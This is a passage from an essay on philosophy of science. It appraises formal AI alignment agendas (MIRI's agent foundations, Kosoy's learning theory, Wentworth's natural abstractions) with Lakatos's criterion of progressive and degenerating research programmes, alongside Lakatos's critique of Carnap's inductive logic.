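# Progressive and degenerating research programmes: Lakatos's criterion applied to formal AI alignment work

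## Lakatos's criterion and the formal alignment agendas

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics and science who taught at the London School of Economics. In the late 1960s he proposed the methodology of scientific research programmes, a way of judging scientific work. A research programme is a series of theories that share certain central commitments and a way of developing them. Lakatos thought that philosophers should judge the whole series by its direction. A programme is *progressive* if its successive theories predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if its revisions only accommodate earlier failures and bring no new successes.

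AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most researchers in the field experiment on existing systems or work on training methods. A few do mathematics, looking for definitions and theorems about ideal or limited reasoners and decision-makers. This subject is called agent theory or agent foundations. A *formal alignment agenda* is a research plan that seeks safe AI partly through definitions and theorems about agents, learning or neural networks.

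Formal alignment agendas are hard to judge because the systems that ultimately matter to them do not exist yet. Nobody can directly check whether the theory works, and a theorem can be correct but irrelevant. Lakatos's criterion is attractive here because it does not depend on whether a programme has reached its goal. It is less clear whether the criterion fits, since he developed it mainly on physics and chemistry, where theories make testable predictions.

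### Why Popper's test was too strict

Karl Popper, whose department Lakatos joined in 1960, held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would prove it wrong, and that scientists should drop it once they make such an observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two cases from astronomy that conflict with this rule. Astronomers knew for decades that the point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts in a way Newton's mechanics could explain only if a sizeable unseen body pulled on the planet, and there seemed to be no such body. They kept Newton's theory anyway until Einstein offered a better one. Copernicus's theory, published in 1543, implied that the nearer stars should appear to shift against the more distant ones over the course of a year, as the earth moves round the sun. Nobody detected this shift until 1838, long after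 astronomers had accepted the earth's motion as fact.

Either these astronomers were behaving unscientifically or Popper had misdescribed good science. Lakatos took the second view. He thought the astronomers had been right to hold on to Newton's theory, even though it turned out to be false.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, generalized the point. He wrote that all theories are "born refuted", because some existing observations already conflict with each new theory when it appears. If a refutation were enough to eliminate a theory, "we would eliminate all science instantly". He therefore separated refuting a theory from rejecting it, which Popper's rule had treated as one. A refutation shows that something in the body of science needs revision, without showing what. Rejecting a theory requires a rival that explains more and has had some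 of its extra predictions confirmed. Lakatos did not regard this as a break with Popper. He distinguished several versions of Popper by numbered subscripts, and credited the most sophisticated with the idea that what counts is the growth of knowledge.

### Core, belt and heuristics

The machinery starts from a point of logic. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not by themselves imply anything about what an observer will see in the night sky. For that one needs further assumptions about the positions, masses and velocities of the planets, and about the instruments. Write C for the laws, B for these auxiliary assumptions, and O for an observation that the two together imply. A failed prediction then gives the following argument:

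1. If C and B, then O.
2. Not O.
3. Therefore, not both C and B.

When a prediction fails, logic does not determine whether C or B is at fault. People who work in a research programme decide beforehand to keep C, which they treat as the *hard core*, and to look for the mistake in B. Lakatos called B the *protective belt* because they change its assumptions as often as necessary to protect the core. The *negative heuristic* is the rule that directs criticism away from the core.

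In his lectures, Lakatos imagined a planet that strays slightly from the path Newton's theory predicts. The Newtonian astronomer continues to trust the law of gravitation and supposes that a small unknown planet is pulling on the first. He calculates its orbit and mass, and has a bigger telescope built to look for it. When the telescope shows nothing, he supposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, calculates where the cloud must be, and sends up a satellite to find it. If the satellite finds no cloud, he may question the theory behind its instruments.

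Lakatos counted this as good science, provided that each new assumption adds a definite new prediction and that some of these predictions are confirmed. To a strict follower of Popper it looks like a refusal to admit defeat, but Lakatos asked for confirmation only "intermittently", a word he chose to leave room for some stubbornness.

The *positive heuristic* is the programme's guidance on which problems to take up next and how to revise the belt. Lakatos's example was Newton, who first worked out the orbit of a single point-like planet around a fixed, point-like sun. This model violates his own third law, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he had both bodies revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets but ignored the forces between them. Next he treated the sun and planets as balls, since a point with mass would have infinite density; the mathematics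 of this step delayed his *Principia* by more than a decade. He then added spin, and after that the forces between planets. He began to look anxiously at the data only at this stage.

No observation prompted the early changes. Newton must have known that his first models were false, and he knew more or less how he would replace them. On Lakatos's account, that foreknowledge makes them models within a programme. This is relevant to agent theory, where the first models are often absurdly idealised (they may assume reasoners with unlimited computing power, for instance). Idealisation alone is no objection, but it matters whether those who use these models have a plan for removing it.

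### Success and degeneration

Lakatos called a research programme theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts facts that its predecessor did not, and empirically progressive if observers then confirm some of these predictions. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating. The predictions must also be surprising, meaning that neither a rival programme nor common knowledge already supplies them, though this requirement later became somewhat less strict.

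Lakatos's standard example of success was Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to calculate a comet's long elliptical orbit from observations of part of its path, and predicted its return. The comet came back more than seventy years later, after his death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, astronomers without Newton's theory might have noticed a comet returning at regular intervals, although they would have had trouble telling it from other comets. They could not have predicted the time and place with anything like Halley's precision. Neither Descartes's theory, in which a fluid whirls the planets round the sun, nor Ptolemy's would have helped them do so.

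Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Its bold early predictions were that the working class would sink into absolute poverty, that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrially developed society, and that socialist societies would have no revolutions and no conflicts of interest with one another. All of these failed. Marxists then explained workers' rising living standards by a theory of imperialism, and found reasons why the revolution had come first to backward Russia, why there had been uprisings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956, and why Russia and China had quarrelled. The programme thus degenerated in two stages, as its adherents first made new predictions that were wrong, then made hardly any and explained events after they had happened.

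Like the astronomer with the dust cloud, the Marxists kept the core and changed the belt. But the astronomer could work out from his repairs where to point the telescope, while according to Lakatos, the Marxists' repairs gave them nothing they could check.

Marxism's failure of Lakatos's test is weak evidence for the test. Lakatos had been a committed Stalinist in Hungary, had helped to purge universities, and had then spent years in a prison camp run by the regime he had served. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later wanted a criterion that would classify Soviet Marxism as unscientific. The test's fit with Newton and Halley is better evidence, because scientists had judged that case long before Lakatos proposed the test.

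The verdict can also change with time. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, taking hydrogen as the unit. He knew that many measurements disagreed and blamed impure samples, which his followers set about purifying. Chlorine still came out at 35.5. Jean Stas, who had worked on the programme himself, gave up in 1860 and declared the idea unfounded. Half a century later Ernest Rutherford's school showed that an apparently pure element can contain atoms of different weights that react identically, so chemical purification could not have separated them. Lakatos concluded that there had never been a reason to eliminate Prout's programme. He also admitted that the Proutians had done nothing to bring about its rescue, which was a by-product of quite different research.

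Lakatos's account also bears on alignment because it allows a hard core to be untestable. Descartes's followers held that the universe is a clockwork in which things move only because other things push them. No single observation contradicts this, since one can always imagine a hidden mechanism. Lakatos accepted such a core as long as the work it inspired kept yielding new facts. He called the Cartesians' redescription of Newton's gravitation in terms of pushes "a mere linguistic exercise" because it produced no new predictions.

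### An appraisal next door: neuroconnectionism

These terms are easy to apply loosely, so it helps to see them applied at length in a field close to AI. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) apply them to the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. These networks consist of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. Critics had pointed out that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it even though people are not misled, and some inferred that networks are no good as models of human vision. Doerig and colleagues reply that this inference holds only if one accepts Popper's rule.

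They first state the programme's hard core, the claim that the best way to understand the brain's computations is to model them in artificial networks, each specified by its architecture, training data, objective and learning rule. They also distinguish the programme from its neighbours, such as simulations that try to copy every biological detail of a neuron, or models that consist of a few interpretable equations. Any particular network proposed as a model of a particular brain function belongs to the protective belt.

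They then trace the history of the belt for vision. An early network called the neocognitron offered a mechanism for what physiologists had found in visual cells. Its successor, HMAX, matched how individual cells in a higher visual area respond, but it did not match the broad pattern of activity there and could not recognise objects in ordinary photographs. The programme shrank, then revived when researchers trained convolutional networks on large collections of photographs and found that the networks' layers resembled successive stages of the visual system. Critics then objected that signals in these networks travelled only forwards, whereas the brain also has connections running back, and that the networks needed huge numbers of labelled examples, which no child gets. Researchers added recurrent connections and found a better match to the brain's activity over time. They also trained networks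 without labels, and the match was about as good as before or better.

One could call the work described so far accommodation. Doerig and colleagues rest their case for progress more on results that nobody had before using the networks. Researchers used networks to design artificial images that activate chosen neurons in an animal's brain more strongly than any natural image does. Bao and colleagues derived a map of object features from a trained network and used it to make sense of patches in the macaque brain whose function had been unknown. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the programme is "highly progressive" and that its present failures guide further research rather than block it.

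The method is worth copying: stating the core in a sentence or two, following the changes in the belt in order, and looking separately for successes that the changes were not designed to produce. The verdict is open to doubt, because the authors work in the programme they are judging and do not say in advance what would count as a roadblock. One of their replies is worrying in this respect. To the objection that networks do not manipulate symbols as people do, they answer partly that networks can in principle approximate any function. That is true, but it would answer almost any objection, and no predictions follow from it. To their credit, they also report that, once the order of the brain's processing stages is taken into account, agreement between networks and the visual system had been falling in recent years as engineers built networks that performed better. A less sympathetic judge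 might have given that finding more weight.

### Three formal agendas

There seems to be no published full-length appraisal of this kind for alignment, at least none of a formal agenda. The division of the three agendas below into core, belt and heuristic is therefore this report's own reconstruction, and the researchers working on them might draw the lines elsewhere. The core consists of what they would presumably keep if a particular theorem or definition proved unsatisfactory.

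Much of the information on where the agendas stood in 2025 comes from Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety. The reviewers call their work shallow; they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. The review is still useful for judging scale. Its lists for 2025 hold ten papers under agent foundations, four under a separate heading for self-modifying agents, six under Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and ten under natural abstractions, the subject of John Wentworth's work. By comparison, the reviewers estimate that more than 500 people at the big laboratories work on improving the behaviour of existing models. They class the three formal agendas as aimed at the worst case, which helps to explain the preference for proofs, since good test results do not settle much if a system might be behaving well only because it has not yet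 met the wrong circumstances.

#### MIRI's agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, set out its agenda in the mid-2010s. In the passage reproduced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI defines a smarter-than-human system as aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The reason it gives for its method is that being confident a system is aligned requires both an implementation that seems to work and "a solid theoretical understanding of why that confidence is justified". MIRI also claims that people can do foundational research today that will make aligned systems easier to build later.

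The hard core plausibly consists of two claims, that justified confidence requires theory and that work on the theory can usefully start before the systems exist. No experiment could directly refute either. If engineers built a powerful system without the theory and it behaved well, a defender could answer that they had been lucky and did not know why it worked. Lakatos allows a hard core to be untestable, but the programme can then be justified only by what it goes on to produce.

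The positive heuristic shows in the list of problems. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, put four of them under the heading of highly reliable agent designs:

- Realistic world-models: how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains the agent itself.
- Decision theory: what makes one action better than another when the agent is a piece of machinery whose choice others may be able to predict.
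- Logical uncertainty: how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent has not had time to prove or disprove.
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can trust a successor cleverer than itself, whose particular actions it cannot foresee.

The agenda also includes error tolerance, meaning designs that stay correctable when their makers have got something wrong, and value specification, the problem of giving a system the right goals. In each of the four design problems, researchers take a classical theory of ideal reasoning, find the assumption that no real agent could satisfy, and try to do without it. This is similar to how Newton started with a fixed, point-like sun and moved to a realistic one.

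The belt then consists of specific formal proposals, such as a decision theory or a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Researchers can discard any of these without changing the core.

The names have shifted over the years, and confusing them can lead to a mistaken appraisal. According to *Agent foundations*, an entry on a personal wiki, MIRI concentrated on the first heading, highly reliable agent designs, so some people use "agent foundations" to mean only that. What MIRI first called naturalized agency later became embedded agency. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than it, and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant built their introduction, *Embedded Agents*, around this idea. One of its first readers asked how much of the alignment problem the subject covered. The respondent offered a partial picture but declined to argue about how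 much work of each kind the field needs, for fear of sliding into a justification of their own research. This restraint is scrupulous, but it leaves outsiders without the link between the mathematics and safe AI on which the agenda's original case rested.

The wiki also mentions a second MIRI agenda, on advanced machine-learning systems, which ended when two researchers left. Lakatos would have assigned this to the "external" history of a subject, the part explained by circumstances and personalities. We can infer little from the departures about whether the ideas were making progress. The same caution applies to MIRI's later change of course.

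Other researchers continue to work on the agenda, and its core is recognisably the same. Arb Research describes the agenda's aim in 2025 as the mathematical clarification of building blocks such as agency, optimisation, decision theory and abstraction. Researchers hope to learn what is impossible and what conditions any aligned system must satisfy, and eventually to design architectures that stay safe when they reflect on and modify themselves. Arb lists self-modification separately, as "tiling agents".

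#### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who has long worked on alignment theory, starts from learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data and computation a learner needs to perform nearly as well as the best available strategy. The learner's shortfall from that strategy is called regret, and a typical theorem bounds it.

Arb Research summarizes the aim as a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and the AIs we would want, and that specifies what it means for two such agents to be aligned with each other. Researchers would then translate between the theory's categories and ours, and derive formal requirements for a training process. Arb Research describes the route to safety as "fix formal epistemology", which means repairing the mathematics of how agents come to know things in order to learn how to avoid deep problems in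 training.

If the summary is right, the core is the claim that one theory can cover both humans and machines and that alignment is a relation definable within it. This is a stronger commitment than MIRI's, because a reader could accept that confidence requires theory and still doubt that people have definable goals. The positive heuristic is to write down a property that a good learner should have, prove that some learner can have it, and then weaken the assumptions until they could hold for a real agent in a real environment.

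The programme's protective belt changes as the work develops, and infra-Bayesianism is a clear example. Much of learning theory assumes that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the learner considers. An embedded agent cannot satisfy this assumption, because the world is bigger than the agent. Kosoy and a colleague who writes as Diffractor therefore developed infra-Bayesianism, in which the agent uses sets of probability distributions instead of the single distribution of a standard Bayesian reasoner, and judges its options by the worst case within the set. The change leaves the hard core intact. It also responds to a difficulty that MIRI's researchers had encountered from a different starting point, so the two programmes are related and to some extent rivals.

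Arb Research names only three people for this agenda, including Kosoy and Diffractor. A programme that small can stall or advance for reasons unrelated to its merits.

#### Wentworth's natural abstractions

The leading idea in John Wentworth's work, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is roughly that different learners in the same world tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, because the world favours certain ways of summarising it. For example, a person and a neural network would both end up with something like the concept of a tree, although they learned it in quite different ways.

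This matters for safety because one might then find human concepts inside a machine. Arb Research describes the goal as a theory of how systems learn concepts, how concepts structure what a system understands, and how to translate between one system's concepts and another's. Researchers could use such a theory to inspect an AI for safety. More ambitiously, they could "retarget its search" by locating the component inside the AI that works like a goal and replacing it with the user's values, expressed in concepts the AI already has.

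The core is harder to identify here. The hypothesis sounds testable, since researchers can compare trained networks, which would suggest that it belongs in the belt. But if two networks turned out to have little in common, Wentworth and his colleagues could reasonably answer that the comparison had used the wrong definition of a concept. This suggests that the core is the claim that good abstractions are a feature of the environment and not of the individual learner, and that the belt consists of particular mathematical definitions of an abstraction and particular ways of detecting one in a network. On this reading, the positive heuristic is to find a definition, prove that learners which satisfy certain conditions will share the abstractions it picks out, and look for those abstractions in real systems.

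Of the three agendas, this one is closest to producing an observation, because trained networks already exist. It also has the most related work outside it. The 2025 review links it to several lines of work on whether different networks form similar representations, some of them unconnected to agent theory. This complicates meeting Lakatos's demand for novelty, because a successful prediction counts for little if a neighbouring programme also makes it.

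Doerig and colleagues could write the history of neuroconnectionism's protective belt as a sequence of clashes with measurements. All three alignment cases lack such clashes. In agent theory, problems usually come from a proof that no agent can satisfy some definition, or from an example in which the definition gives an absurd result. Whether these count as refutations in the relevant sense is a question about mathematics that Lakatos's account of physics does not answer.

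### Lakatos and Kuhn in talk about AI

Lakatos's vocabulary appears occasionally in debates about AI, mostly in passing. One longer application is a 2026 post that an independent researcher submitted to LessWrong, a forum where much alignment theory first appears. It concerns the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI), not any alignment agenda. The author argues that each time AI systems met the accepted standard for AGI, or embarrassed those who had set it, people changed the definition. The standard was first human-level ability, with the Turing test as a benchmark, then graded levels of capability, then performance at most economically valuable work, and finally the claim that AGI is already here. The author classes the AGI programme as degenerating because these changes followed the anomalies and produced no predictions.

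The observation about shifting definitions has some merit, but the appraisal is much weaker than the one by Doerig and colleagues. The author proposes their own programme and lists five predictions from it, all marked as confirmed. One is that definitions of AGI will go on shrinking, but the evidence is the same series of changes that the argument started from, and a programme earns no credit for predicting what was already known. Another relies on the collapse of scores on a test of abstract puzzles, and AI systems have since improved a great deal on tests of that kind. LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text that relies heavily on language models, so the post hardly shows that the vocabulary has caught on.

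People in the field more often use the term "pre-paradigmatic", which comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science whom Lakatos was arguing against. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short entry by the agent foundations group Dovetail, notes that people often apply this label to agent foundations and to alignment generally. It means that researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. According to the entry, they do broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. For this reason, Dovetail frames many of its research problems as attempts to remove confusion or find definitions.

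Both descriptions can be true at once. A field without a common paradigm may contain several programmes, each with its own core. Lakatos suggested that a research programme is Kuhn's paradigm described objectively, in terms of theories and problems rather than the scientific community's state of mind. But calling a field "pre-paradigmatic" doesn't indicate whether it is making progress. A field can stay in that condition for fifty years without anyone having gone wrong, and the label applies to a long search for definitions whether or not the search is getting closer. Applying Lakatos's terms at least requires asking what each new definition made possible that the previous one did not. He also wrote that one must treat "budding programmes leniently", but did not say for how long.

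## Lakatos's own case against a formal programme: Carnap's inductive logic

Lakatos himself once applied the idea of degeneration to formal work, in his essay *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (1968, reprinted 1978). The essay is about Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German-born philosopher and leading logical positivist. From about 1940 until his death, Carnap and a few colleagues developed definitions, axioms and theorems about how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

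Lakatos judged Carnap's programme by comparing the problem Carnap started with to the one he ended up with. He could not accuse the programme of failed predictions, because it made none. Teddy Groves, who defends Carnap in his doctoral thesis *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!* (2015), quotes a 1967 manuscript in which Lakatos admits that the programme "does not attempt to set up theories that can clash with facts". Lakatos's essay is therefore the nearest thing to a precedent for judging a formal alignment agenda.

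### Carnap's formula

Carnap wanted to express how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis as a number between 0 and 1. He thought that the number depended only on the logical relation between the two, so that someone who understood both could work it out without further observation.

Carnap used simple formal languages in which names stand for individuals, such as the trials of an experiment, and predicates stand for properties, such as the possible results. A measure function m gives each sentence of the language a probability. The degree to which evidence e confirms hypothesis h is m(h and e) divided by m(e).

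The laws of probability leave the choice of m almost entirely open, so Carnap added further axioms. One of them, now known as exchangeability, makes the order of the trials irrelevant. Another makes the probability of a given result on the next trial depend only on how many trials there have been and how many of them had that result. Together they lead to the formula in his 1952 book *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (where only two results are possible, one has to add a further assumption). The probability that the next trial will have result i is

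(nᵢ + λ/k) / (n + λ)

where n is the number of trials so far, nᵢ is the number that had result i, and k is the number of possible results. The remaining symbol, λ (lambda), is a number that the user chooses. Before any trials, every result has probability 1/k. As trials accumulate, the probability moves towards the observed frequency nᵢ/n, and λ determines how fast. It works as if the user had already seen λ imaginary trials, spread evenly over the possible results. A user who sets λ at zero follows the observed frequency alone, and one who makes it infinite never learns anything.

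If the only possible results are success and failure, then k = 2, and setting λ to 2 turns the formula into (nᵢ + 1)/(n + 2). After 10 successes in 10 trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 11/12. The probability that the next 100 trials all succeed is 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 110/111, which cancels to 11/111, or about 10 per cent.

In general, the probability of N further successes in a row is 11/(11 + N), which approaches zero as N grows. The law that every trial in an endless series will succeed therefore has probability zero. More evidence does not help, because after a million successes the probability is 1,000,001/(1,000,001 + N), which also approaches zero. Changing λ does not solve the problem either. Any positive λ still gives the law probability zero, and λ = 0 makes it certain after a single success.

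### From laws to their next instances

Karl Popper raised this objection to Carnap many times. The theories that scientists care about are mostly universal laws. If all of them have probability zero whatever the evidence, scientists cannot use those probabilities to show that they have better grounds for Newton's law of gravitation than for a law that nobody has tested.

Carnap had an answer in his *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He proposed to measure the support for a law by its "instance confirmation", the probability that the next case will conform to it. In the example above, this raises the figure from zero to 11/12. Carnap gave the example of an engineer who relies on a law of physics when he builds a bridge. The engineer is betting only that the law will not fail for this bridge, not that it holds everywhere and for ever. Carnap also argued that people can often do without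 the law and reason directly from past cases to the next one. He did not expect inductive logic to cover something as complex as Einstein's general theory of relativity, but he pointed out that deductive logic is useful even though scientists leave much of their deductive reasoning unformalised.

This is a sensible account of what engineers need, but it replaces the question of how well the evidence supports a theory with a question about the next observation. Two laws that agree about the next trial but disagree about everything after it will have the same instance confirmation.

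### The charge of a degenerating problem-shift

Lakatos counted the move from laws to instances among the programme's retreats, but he based his verdict on a wider retreat from the original problem. In the introduction to *Changes in the problem of inductive logic*, he describes how researchers in a busy programme can drift away from the problem they began with. Fully occupied with technical puzzles, they stop asking how much of the original problem they have solved or which of their basic positions they have given up. Lakatos calls this change of problem a *problem-shift*. It is progressive if the new problem is more interesting than the old one and degenerating if it is less interesting. In the extreme case, researchers end up solving only problems they created while trying to solve the original one.

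According to Lakatos, Carnap at first aimed to find axioms for degrees of confirmation that inductive intuition could recognise as true, build a complete language in which to state all of science, and define the right measure function for that language. With such a system, anyone could have judged how rational it was to believe a given scientific theory.

Lakatos argued that no such system was possible, because a major new theory changes the language of science and therefore which observations bear on which hypotheses. The inductive machine, he wrote, "may have to be reprogrammed with each new major theoretical advance". On his account, by the 1960s Carnap offered only a calculus for keeping beliefs consistent with one another and no longer claimed to say which beliefs were rational. Lakatos thought such a calculus had at best marginal significance for the philosophy of science, and that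 historians might have to record a degenerating problem-shift.

The essay thus gives a test that needs no experiments, which is whether the programme now solves only problems it created itself. Solving some such problems is not enough to fail the test, since Lakatos granted that every successful programme creates some of its own. Newton's programme, for example, created the problem of how balls attract each other, and solving it brought his models closer to real planets.

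Carnap's λ shows how hard the test can be to apply, because a puzzle that seems internal to one programme may also turn up in another field under a different name. Nobody would have asked what value λ should have without Carnap's formula, but statisticians who combine prior expectations with data also have to decide how much weight the expectations deserve. Groves, drawing on work by Sandy Zabell, points out that one popular family of statistical models makes the same assumption as Carnap's formula about which features of the data matter.

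"Less interesting" is also a matter of judgement, and Lakatos was not a neutral judge. His essay grew out of a London conference in July 1965, which he and Popper helped to organise and Carnap attended. Lakatos edited the proceedings, and in his own contribution contrasted Carnap's approach with the "critical empiricism" that he shared with Popper. Carnap saw an early draft, criticised several points in a letter and asked Lakatos to leave the essay out of the volume. That draft did not yet contain the main argument for degeneration, and Carnap never published a reply. According to Groves, philosophers still widely accept Lakatos's verdict.

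### Groves's reply

Groves states his conclusion in the title of an article, *Lakatos's criticism of Carnapian inductive logic was mistaken* (2016), and argues for it at length in the thesis. Lakatos's criticism depends on Carnap having abandoned an earlier aim. Groves replies that Carnap never set out to find true axioms or to judge scientific theories, so he had no such aim to abandon.

Carnap called his aim *explication*, which means replacing a vague concept with an exact one that is useful for some purpose. In 1950, at the start of the programme's main period, he described his system as a reconstruction of the inductive thinking people already use in science and everyday life. Three years later he compared himself to Aristotle, who gave people exact rules for the deductive reasoning they had always used. Carnap also held that choosing between formal systems is a practical matter, because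 a system can be more or less convenient but not true or false.

Groves traces the misreading partly to Carnap's own wording. In the 1950 book, Carnap called statements about degrees of confirmation objective, logical and analytic, and said that he meant the same concept as the economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes believed that the mind can perceive real relations of support between propositions. Carnap did not share this belief and warned his readers against placing such relations in "a Platonic heaven", but the difference was easy to miss. Another critic, Wesley Salmon, read the history in the opposite order, with Carnap content with formalisation at first and only later claiming to justify induction.

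The quotations support Groves on the question of true axioms, but some of Lakatos's complaint still holds. In 1950 Carnap proposed a single measure function. By 1952 he had infinitely many, one for each value of λ, and his last work allowed even more. He also came to expect a system to apply less widely. In 1952 he expected a person to use one inductive method for all problems, but in the late 1960s he agreed that each scientific investigation might need its own language and measure functions.

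Groves attributes the growing number of functions to technical progress, since Carnap and his colleagues kept finding ways to describe larger sets of them. But this also meant losing a method that applied to every problem, which could have guided people where they had no firm intuitions. They get less guidance if they choose a new system each time to suit what they already assume. Even in 1950, Carnap had promised a "critically corrected" reconstruction of ordinary reasoning, which suggests that he hoped to improve people's habits as well as record them.

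Groves also argues that the programme was progressive. He first modifies Lakatos's criterion so that the hard core can contain aims and methods as well as claims about the world. In his version, Carnap's core had three commitments: to explicate assumptions about inductive reasoning, to do so with systems of measure functions, and to judge each system by its usefulness. The protective belt consisted of claims that a particular system captures a particular assumption. Groves then replaces confirmed predictions with usefulness in science and everyday life as the test of progress.

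The protective belt certainly grew as Carnap and his colleagues devised ways to represent reasoning from similarity, uncertain evidence and a person's reluctance to change their mind. They largely followed plans that Carnap had laid out in 1945 and 1950. Some of the work was less original because the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had already done it.

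The evidence of usefulness is much weaker. Groves admits that there are few examples of scientists usefully applying Carnap's systems, and quotes Carnap's regret that statisticians had hardly responded to his arguments. He relies on the programme's potential, and notes that Lakatos allowed programmes a long time to succeed. But Lakatos also expected at least occasional success, and by Groves's own measure the programme had achieved very little some seventy years after Carnap introduced it. Groves's evidence refutes the charge that Carnap abandoned his original aim, but it does not establish that the programme was progressive.

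Most of the disagreement comes from how Lakatos and Groves describe the hard core. Lakatos included a search for true axioms and found that Carnap had given up that search, while Groves included a commitment to usefulness and found continuity in Carnap's work. Groves acknowledges an objection from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend that applies to both descriptions. Researchers rarely say which commitments they would never give up, so the person judging them has to decide. For an alignment agenda, one safeguard is to take the original problem from what the founders wrote at the time, such as MIRI's list of problems.

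### Hintikka and Solomonoff

The zero probability of laws came from Carnap's measure functions, not from inductive logic as such. Carnap had said it would be interesting to investigate systems in which laws could have a probability above zero, and in the mid-1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed some. Hintikka first divided the initial probability among statements about which kinds of thing exist.

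The example with two possible results has three such statements: all trials succeed, all fail, or some succeed and some fail. If each has a prior probability of 1/3, and Carnap's formula with λ = 2 applies in the mixed case, then a run of 10 successes is certain if all trials succeed and has probability 1/11 in the mixed case. After such a run, the law that all trials succeed has probability 1/(1 + 1/11), or 11/12.

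| Prediction after 10 successes in 10 trials | Carnap's formula, λ = 2 | Hintikka's approach, equal starting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The next trial succeeds | 11/12 (0.917) | 143/144 (0.993) |
| The next 100 trials all succeed | 11/111 (0.099) | 308/333 (0.925) |
| Every future trial succeeds | 0 | 11/12 (0.917) |

The law has a positive probability at the end only because Hintikka gave it one at the start, but the evidence then raises that probability from 1/3 to 11/12. In Carnap's system, no amount of evidence could raise it at all. With Hintikka's change, one can again ask Carnap's question about laws as well as about their next instances. It is less clear which programme deserves the credit. Groves treats the Finnish inductive logicians as a related but largely separate programme that had developed from Keynes's work in its own way.

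Carnap's formula also could not detect patterns in the order of observations, because one of its axioms makes order irrelevant. In 1946 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described a series of observations in which red and black objects strictly alternate. After 50 of each, the formula with λ = 2 gives the next object a probability of 51/102, or one half, of being red, even though the pattern makes the next color easy to predict. Carnap answered that more sophisticated systems would deal with such cases. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued more generally that if a pattern continues for long enough, a good method should eventually give the next observation a better than even chance of fitting it. Carnap's approach could not easily meet this requirement, so Putnam concluded that measure functions were the wrong tool.

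The American researcher Ray Solomonoff kept the measure function and changed what it measured. He had been a student at the University of Chicago when Carnap taught there, and in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964) he stated his problem in Carnap's terms, as the degree to which a string of symbols confirms a hypothesis about how it continues. His method works as follows:

1. Write the observations so far as a string of symbols.
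2. Consider every program for a general-purpose computer whose output begins with that string.
3. Give a program that is ℓ bits long the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves the weight. (A suitable way of coding the programs keeps the total from exceeding 1.)
4. The probability of a given next symbol is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs which print that symbol next.

A very short program prints red and black alternately, so this program and others that agree with it soon have most of the weight. Another short program prints "success" forever, and its weight does not shrink as the run gets longer. The law that every trial succeeds therefore keeps a positive probability.

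No computer can carry out Solomonoff's calculation exactly. The answer also depends on which general-purpose computer one chooses, just as Carnap's answers depended on his choice of language and λ, although in Solomonoff's case the effect of the choice generally fades as observations accumulate. The theory nevertheless became a standard description of an ideal predictor. MIRI's researchers took it as a starting point for the problem of realistic world-models, and in their later work on logical induction they studied a similar question about unproved mathematical statements.

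These results weaken the 1968 verdict more than Groves's textual argument does. Stas could not have foreseen the physics that later rescued Prout's idea about atomic weights, but Lakatos could have known about the relevant work. Solomonoff had published four years before the essay appeared, and Hintikka contributed to the proceedings Lakatos was editing. A mathematical theory of confirmation was already proving more than marginally significant, partly in a field a philosopher of science might not have thought to check.

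Lakatos's verdict holds up better when limited to Carnap and his immediate colleagues. They did little to restore probabilities to laws, and after 1970 many moved on to other subjects. Solomonoff's success is not simply theirs, because he gave up the formal languages and the exchangeability axiom that had made Carnap's mathematics manageable. He kept their question and the idea of answering it with a measure fixed in advance. Lakatos had judged the programme and its problem together, but other people made progress on the problem.

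## From self-improving agents to logical induction: a chain of problems traced

In 2013 researchers at MIRI were asking how an AI could justifiably trust a more capable AI that it had designed. Three years later their most ambitious result was a method for assigning probabilities to statements of arithmetic. This looks like the drift that Lakatos saw in Carnap's programme, from a question many people care about to one that only specialists would ask. Checking whether it is requires going through the steps in between and asking at each one whether the new problem matters to anyone outside the programme, whether anybody applied its solution to the original question, and what remained unsolved. MIRI's researchers do not describe their work in Lakatos's terms, so the verdicts here are this report's.

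The sequence is also partly hindsight. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski, who has worked on these problems for many years, explains the research by going from trust in successors to logical uncertainty to logical induction. But MIRI's agenda of the mid-2010s listed trust in successors and logical uncertainty as separate problems.

### Trusting what one cannot predict

The original question on MIRI's list is called Vingean reflection. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares apply it to a self-improving AI, which must reason reliably about its own future versions. The problem is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on how hard it is to write a character smarter than oneself.

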